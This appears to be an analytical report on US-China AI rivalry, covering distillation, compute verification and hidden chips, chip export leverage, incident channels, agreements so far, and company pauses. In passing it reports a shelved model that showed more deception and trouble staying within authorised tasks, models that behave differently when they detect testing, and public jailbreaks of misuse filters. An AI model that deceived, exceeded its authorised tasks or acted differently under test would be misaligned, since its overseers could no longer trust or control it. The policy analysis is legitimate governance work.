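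Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated use of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Distillation could weaken American limits on selling advanced chips to China, because developers that use it need fewer chips. Chinese officials defended it in July 2026 as a standard technique. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

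Distillation gives China much of what the leader offers in Stafford and Trager's deal without China having to promise anything in return, so the United States has less to bargain with. Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). American officials would find it hard to defend a deal that shared more of the technology.

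Distillation keeps China close enough for the United States to take it seriously as a competitor, but a country that relies on copying is unlikely to overtake the one it copies. These are roughly the conditions for a deal. American chip controls weaken them. Judging by the model, Washington would lose its main reason to negotiate if the controls succeeded completely.

Nobody can tell whether the real gap is in the right range, because it is measured in months and there is no way to convert months into the discoveries used in the model. The everyday benefits of AI are probably a bigger obstacle, because AI is already so valuable to businesses and armies that both countries would keep developing it almost regardless of the gap. A more plausible deal is a narrower one in which China would give up a few especially dangerous kinds of AI system in return for safety methods, chips or access to American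 models.

American companies could stop much of the distillation by not releasing their best models. Mills reports that people in the industry are already debating this for safety reasons. But the Chinese government could then no longer observe the strongest American models, and it might assume the worst about how far ahead they are.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, for example if a rival attacked to prevent a decisive American lead, or if competition over Taiwan's chip factories turned a crisis into a conflict. People might also lose control of AI altogether, because a race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the rivals to work together.

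Their most important factual claim is that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that traces the claim that there is a race almost entirely to American sources, many of them in the technology industry. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports.

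This evidence covers only China's public actions. The distillation documents show that Chinese developers are working hard to catch up, but a country can want good AI products without gambling on superintelligence. Whether China is racing matters because a mistaken belief that it is can start a real race. In the example where the loss from coming second is 40, an American government that thought there was even a 10% chance that China was racing would do better to race, and China would then have good reason to do the same.

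Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead and then use part of it for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula partly supports this, because a larger lead (*d*) allows more safety (*s*). But the formula treats the lead as given, and trying to build one may make the rival speed up or become more hostile. If enmity doubles along with the lead, safety does not improve. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be controlled, so it might not use the lead for safety.

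### Does restraint pay for one party alone?

Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls only to 7.8%, and the company that stopped is the only one to give up what it would have gained by continuing. If four of the five are American and the US government stops them all, the chance falls to 2%. A government therefore gets much more protection from acting alone than a company does, but it risks coming second to another country.

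An AI company that turns down business may lose it to a rival. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). One researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building dangerous systems because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear may be sincere, but if every company gives the same reason, none of them will stop.

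Companies and governments benefit from some kinds of restraint even if their rivals show none. A company benefits from securing its models against theft and from testing them before they can damage its customers or its own systems. A government benefits from keeping unreliable AI away from its nuclear weapons. Both should also want to delay a system they clearly can't control, since it would give them no reliable advantage. They have much less reason to hold back alone when a system seems controllable and valuable but carries a small chance of disaster, because the developer gets most of the profit and the rest of the world bears most of the risk.

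A leading company or country can also pause to improve safety and stay ahead, as long as the pause is shorter than its lead. With a six-month lead, it could stop for three months but not nine. Distillation shortens the lead and therefore the possible pause, so American companies have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to prevent it.

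## Advanced AI: could limits be checked, and could holdouts be made to join

It makes sense for a developer to pause for longer than its lead only if its rivals stop too and it can check whether they have. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two governments could manage this without trust, by agreeing on warning signs and enforceable brakes.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the checking into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that the AI work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that it is not doing other work in secret. How hard this is depends on what the agreement limits:

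| Limit on | What others can observe | Methods that exist | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The output of a few factories, sales records | Factory inspections, tracing of sales | Chips already sold |
| Large training runs | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use, records of computation | Satellites, on-site inspectors | Proof of what the chips computed |
| Release | Whether the public can use a model | Anyone can look | Use inside a company or government |
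| Particular uses, such as weapons design | Very little from outside | Cloud companies' customer records, whistleblowers, spies | Secret government work |

Most proposals limit chips and training because they are the physical part of AI. Training one of the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips running for months. The chips fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town. A ban on dangerous uses would be more direct but harder to check, because an AI system that designs a weapon can run on the same chips as one that designs a drug.

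### What inspectors could do now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips on a scale from ready to speculative. Inspectors can already visit data centres and read their electricity meters. Cloud companies keep detailed records of what their customers' chips do, and software can use these records to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work.

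A method for checking a chip's location is nearly ready. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. An answer from Beijing would take at least 30 milliseconds. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run such checks for under $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing location checks on export controls first, to learn how well they work before a treaty depends on them.

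The verification methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. They include on-chip meters that count operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or about five and a half to eight years in total.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville, 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An idle data centre is easy to check because it uses little power, but it cannot serve customers, so weak verification makes a pause more expensive but not impossible. Better verification tools would let data centres reopen for permitted work.

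Companies could start sooner by opening their records to auditors. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants them to report regularly how much computing they devote to AI research, safety research and serving customers. He argues that nearly any limit short of a shutdown needs these disclosures, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching.

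*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a log of every job and the chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic version, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000.

### Inspection without theft

The conflict between inspection and security is unusually sharp for AI, because inspectors who copy a model have the model itself, while inspectors who learn how a missile works still have to build one.

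Under one proposal, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each, a short code that reveals nothing about the copy but stops matching if anyone alters it. Inspectors later pick stretches of training at random, and a sealed computer that both sides have examined repeats them and reports only whether the results match. If the developer has falsified 5% of the stretches, inspectors who check 60 of them will catch the falsification about 95% of the time.

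This would not reveal work that the developer left out of the record. Inspectors could look for such work by comparing the record with the data centre's electricity use. If the declared jobs should have used 7 megawatts and the data centre drew 10, some work is missing from the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, using equipment that does not depend on a processor both sides trust. Baker and colleagues warn that many such technologies have not been built or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

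The earlier inspection example shows how much the secrecy tools matter. Keeping the deal is again worth 10 to each side and successful cheating is worth 50, so inspectors need at least an 80% chance of catching it. If thorough inspections also gave away secrets worth 40, the inspected country could safely allow inspections with at most a 25% chance of catching cheating, and there would be no deal. If sealed devices cut the value of those secrets to 12, that limit would rise to 83%, just above the 80% needed for a deal.

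Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. If a secret project employs 200 people and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. But people who fear prison, or believe in the project, may all stay silent for years, as in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### Hidden chips and cheaper training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but has traced only 15% of them to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

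Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried hard might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

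Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on the limit. Proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations for a single training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a secret run would take this long to reach the limit:

| Limit in operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
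| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A high limit is fairly easy to check but permits much more powerful AI. The lowest limit in the table is from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who propose an agreement led by the United States and China. They would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s, about two servers, which inspectors could not find from outside.

Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds annually, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could then train it in 11 months instead of eight years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspect more sites, including smaller ones.

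Developers can also get around a limit on training runs by distilling a stronger model, fine-tuning an existing one (typically with less than 1% of the original computing), or running a finished model for longer on each answer. Openly released models are even harder to control, because anyone can copy and modify them and the developer cannot recall them. A country could therefore prove that it had obeyed a computing limit and still have a dangerous system.

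Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites, goes further, arguing that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the most capable ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up. For now, limits on computing could probably delay a violator by months or years, but they cannot permanently stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

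### Chips as leverage over holdouts

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits. If these suppliers sold only to countries that accepted limits on AI, access to chips could attract holdouts as access to trade did under the ozone treaty. A few governments could impose this restriction without waiting for a majority of countries to join.

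Suppose a rival with access to imported chips values unrestricted AI development at 10 and development within the agreed limits at 7. With only its own chips, it values unrestricted development at 4 and development within the limits at 2.

| | Suppliers sell to everyone | Suppliers sell only to members | Suppliers never sell to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival joins | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| The rival stays out | 10 | 4 | 4 |

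Only the middle policy gives the rival a reason to join. Current American policy is closer to the right-hand column, because the United States restricts chip sales to stay ahead of China and has not offered to lift the restrictions in return for limits on AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept export controls out of the talks when it proposed the system to Chinese officials in September 2026. Even the chips Washington had licensed for sale were not reaching China, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI supply networks from risks involving China (*United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, EconoTimes, 2026).

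Export controls also weaken the leverage over time by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry. If domestic chips raised the value of staying out from 4 to 8, China would refuse even the middle offer. Ansari expects the opportunity to narrow, while Koopmanschap and Barten think chip supply is unlikely to become less concentrated in the next few years. Both could be right, but the chip meters described above might not be widespread before the leverage is gone.

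Chip supply is also poor leverage over the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory refuse to sell to it, but all three depend on it for their defence. A Chinese government might therefore believe that only China would be badly hurt if it left a chip agreement.

American restraint could itself put some pressure on China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American development would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. This would work only as long as China relied heavily on copying.

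### Who would control the switch

Some proposals would build enforcement into the chip itself. The chip would regularly need a new digital licence and would slow down or stop without one. A government with a good laboratory could probably break this lock on a few chips, but breaking it on thousands, one by one, would be impractical. Ansari therefore thinks the lock only has to leave evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do.

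Whoever issued the licences could disable another country's hospitals, banks and military systems. No nuclear inspector has comparable power. Many governments would reject such a licensing system, especially if the issuer were American. The same system could help large AI companies keep out smaller competitors, or help an oppressive government decide who may use AI.

Ansari describes proposals to share control among several governments, but nobody has worked out the details, and the voting rule is hard to choose. Requiring every government to agree before chips can be switched off would let a violator protect itself, while requiring every government to agree to keep them running would let any one government shut down the others' chips. Baker and colleagues recommend restricting checks to very large amounts of computing and being cautious about tools that can both monitor and enforce. Keeping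 the two functions separate is probably wise, since governments may accept monitoring of their chips long before they let others switch them off.

### What a rival could gain by joining

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) notes that the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy and the chemical weapons agency helps its members with peaceful chemistry. An AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way. That might persuade countries with little AI of their own to join, but China already has good AI products and would want more than that.

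Some side payments are easier to withdraw than others. The United States could cut off online access to a model within minutes if the recipient broke the agreement. It could stop further chip deliveries but not recover earlier ones, and it could never take back a technical method. Online access is therefore the safest of these to offer, although it allows distillation, in which the recipient trains its own model on the outputs of the first. China also might not want to rely on a service that its rival can switch off.

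Baker and colleagues suggest that countries could replace some sweeping bans on chip exports with sales that let inspectors verify how the chips are used. The seller would earn money and the buyer would get chips. This is the most promising side payment because it gives the buyer a reason to accept the inspections it depends on, but the tools needed for those inspections are not ready.

### Is there a safer substitute?

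For AI, the closest equivalent to the cheap substitutes for CFCs would be to keep using today's systems while halting work on more dangerous ones, as Scher and colleagues propose. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its computing spent on making AI more capable from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Continuing to use today's systems could preserve much of AI's economic benefit, particularly if Kapoor and colleagues are right that people and organisations take years to adopt new technology.

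However, a government that wants better AI than its rival gains no advantage if both keep the AI they already have.

A powerful system that was reliably safe would be a better substitute, but nobody has one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test of one system's defences against misuse. In 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

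### Safety research that rivals could share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines similar opportunities in AI. It assesses whether joint work would make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm.

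| Area | Example | Could it strengthen a rival's AI? | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Mostly not, because it checks claims and does not improve models | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and a partner could build in a hidden flaw |
| Protocols | Common standards for reporting AI incidents | Hardly, because they record what both sides know | Countries may shape standards to suit themselves |
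| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Yes, because the same machines can train powerful models | Misuse or sabotage by a partner |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | Yes, if they share ways of bringing out a model's full abilities | Some tests use secret knowledge of weapons or networks |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas, but they don't rule out the other two. Their concern about evaluations is reasonable, because telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and developers later built it into their products.

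The ranking covers the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. The Carnegie Endowment considers ways of testing AI for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, among the most valuable things the United States and China could share, though evaluations are one of the harder areas for cooperation. Tests for evading control look like the better place to start, since they need not include instructions for making a weapon.

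RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It argues that even a few months' technical lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up, and that it is safer to discuss non-technical subjects such as risk management. But such talks alone will not produce inspection tools that both countries trust. Verification research is a better compromise, and it has begun. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), which examines how to turn broad safety goals into claims that each country could check.

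### How an agreement would end

Governments may be more willing to accept limits if they know when the limits will be lifted. Finke examined eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified what would have to be achieved for it to end. The treaties mainly set rules for countries that wanted to leave early.

He recommends that an AI agreement last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This avoids defining "safe enough" before anyone knows how, but it favours a government that wants the limits to end, since it can refuse to agree. Companies could also spend the fifth year preparing to race.

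A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built major AI data centre had taken about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

The notice period protects members less well against each other. A member that already has enough chips could start a forbidden training run on the day it leaves, or earlier if inspectors lose access when it gives notice. Inspections would therefore have to continue until the notice period ends. Even then, the other members would have only four months to decide whether to race as well.

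## What states and companies have agreed on AI so far

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build, so there has been nothing for inspectors to check. On the five-step scale, which starts with talks and ends with limits backed by penalties, nothing the United States and China have agreed with each other on AI goes beyond step three.

| Agreement | Parties | What it commits them to do | Step |
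|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Keep meeting and support shared research on the risks | 2 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | Publish safety plans and hold back models that exceed limits each company sets for itself | 3 |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands | 3 |
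| Beijing summit, May 2026 | United States, China | Hold talks | 1 |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Hold more talks and set up a channel, with no stated duty to use it | 1, or 2 once they use the channel |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | United States, China | Involve humans in military decisions, according to the American side | 3 at most |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | 3 |

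The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the only binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but not national defence, and it does not include China.

### The early declarations

At Bletchley Park in England, governments acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They also backed a scientific review of the risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This gave rivals a common description of the danger, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, but neither step required developers to change anything.

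The companies that made the Seoul commitments, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. Each company sets that level itself, can revise it, and judges whether a model exceeds it, so the promise is a weaker restriction than it would be if someone else set the level. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

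In Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and each country is safer keeping this promise even if the other breaks it. Keohane would therefore probably call the agreement harmony. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check that it is complying. The agreement doesn't cover AI that detects an apparent attack or recommends a response, though such a system could largely determine what a president does with ten minutes to decide.

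### Two texts of one agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares that meeting to "setting up the table" and finds no concrete results. More than two years then passed without another official dialogue, as Xiao (2026) complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

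Some former American officials support talks for reasons that have little to do with a shared danger. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who said talks show Americans where China's AI is going. She added that a country that stays away cannot understand its rival's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Her argument is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it gives Beijing an equally good reason to reveal very little.

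The talks resumed in September as part of trade negotiations, and after Xi's visit to Washington that month each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
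| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House announced that the U.S. and Chinese leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Two days later, China's foreign ministry was still calling it artificial intelligence, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The difference would matter if American officials took the term literally, since most incidents involve systems that are not superintelligent. It probably matters less than the fact that neither the White House's text nor the ministry's defines an incident.

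China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The official list of eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes the AI dialogue as its seventh item but omits that promise.

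### What an incident channel could do

Like the 1963 hotline, the channel would not reduce either side's power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects it to carry swift warnings about serious incidents involving either country's models. As of 17 November, nobody had announced who would staff it, what they should report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

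A telephone line alone would do little to prevent that mistake. Suppose an AI agent from country A shuts down part of country B's power grid, and B thinks there is a 30% chance that A did it on purpose. A calls to say it was an accident. A would always make that call after an accident, but it would also make it after 90% of deliberate attacks, so the call lowers B's estimate only to 28%. Suppose A then sends technical records that it could produce after 90% of accidents but could fake after only 10% of attacks. B's estimate falls below 5%. The records might also reveal how A's systems work, so officials would need to decide in advance what they can safely send.

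*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that officials would practice using through regular exchanges outside emergencies. It would cover accidents, theft and misuse by third parties, and leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. The design is sensible, but nobody may know in the first hours after an incident which kind it is. Because the channel is voluntary, a government could also stay silent about an embarrassing incident, as China did at first with SARS.

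A more basic doubt is whether either government has the staff to do this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that approval from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and authorise action.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump also warned during the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

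The only specific promise comes from Bessent, who described it in two different ways on television the next day. AsiaOne reports that he first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own targets in a battle already under way would break the first version of the promise but not the second. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

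The separate dialogue between officials was also due in November. Bessent wanted it to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems, but China's public summary did not mention such checks. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, and neither appears to have announced since that it took place. If they count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, they kept to the schedule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

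### Wider agreements

On 9 November, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories can therefore decide when outside testing is "appropriate".

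The Paris Call required little of OpenAI and Anthropic that they had not already asked for. In September their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had both called for shared incident alerts at the UN Security Council. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted to start with promises every country could accept, such as not using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways for governments to check on one another.

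UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November, calling on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate and is still not in force. American opposition makes Guterres's deadline even less realistic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already said that talks with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

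China says it wants the UN to have a central role. It has also started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Roytburg reports that its 29 founding countries included no major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of the founders, warned the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny technology to others. Many developing countries may therefore want access to AI in return for accepting limits, as they wanted vaccines in return for virus samples.

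### What the companies have done

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses the most computing power. Anthropic will also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues.

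The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and its rivals can carry on as before. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its models much harder to steal, a benefit the estimate doesn't measure.

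Anthropic delayed without waiting for a rival to do the same, so the delay is restraint but not cooperation, which here means holding back because others do. The delay could lead to cooperation if it made OpenAI or Google more confident that Anthropic would keep to a joint pause.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is easier to explain by self-interest. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers would not want an AI agent with those faults, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Altman told the Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would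 do so again. Such decisions show that a company can sometimes delay a model despite competition, but not that it would give up one that worked well.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, is the closest the two companies have come to cooperating. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, which protects data and communications. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

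Keeping such a weakness secret is a weakest-link problem. If OpenAI published it, Anthropic's secrecy would protect nobody, so each company has more reason to keep the secret if the other does. That fits the definition of cooperation, but both companies rely on cryptography and were under government pressure, so each might have kept the secret whatever the other did. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within a few laboratories. Each additional laboratory that finds the weakness would also have to keep it secret.

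### When slowing down together may be illegal

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle that states do not. The Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement to produce less, whatever its motive.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case looks weak on the public record, because American law generally protects companies that ask the government to regulate them, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to suggest a conspiracy.

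An actual agreement to pause would be much harder to defend in court. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this, holding that a company cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies defending a pause would be making a very similar argument. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so if 50 million subscribers each lost $20 because of a pause, the companies could owe $3 billion.

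Antitrust law discourages companies from joining an agreement, whereas the ozone treaty's trade ban discouraged countries from staying out of one. Antitrust law also makes the companies' behaviour harder to interpret, because a company that slowed down only because its rivals did would have good reason to say it had decided independently.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since companies allowed to discuss safety in private could also discuss prices, or agree on standards that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. Roytburg notes that the testing and verification Anthropic and OpenAI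 propose would be easiest for a few well-funded companies.

Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results and warnings. The Justice Department (DOJ), which enforces the Sherman Act, can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but this does not stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers from suing. A joint pause would therefore need stronger protection. Precedents include a 2015 law that exempted companies sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act, which protects some government-approved agreements between companies. The government could also avoid the problem by ordering every company to stop. In September Trump instead wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

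### Foundations or cheap promises

Several important agreements began with steps as small as these. The superpowers agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and the test ban in August. The Vienna Convention on ozone set no limits, but governments followed it with the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that even a limited official dialogue matters because Chinese officials learn from it that their leaders approve of the subject.

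Talks could also be useful without leading to a treaty. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that countries exchange methods for measuring loss-of-control risks and for testing models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Each country could then make its own AI safer without promising to limit its development. Sheehan hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

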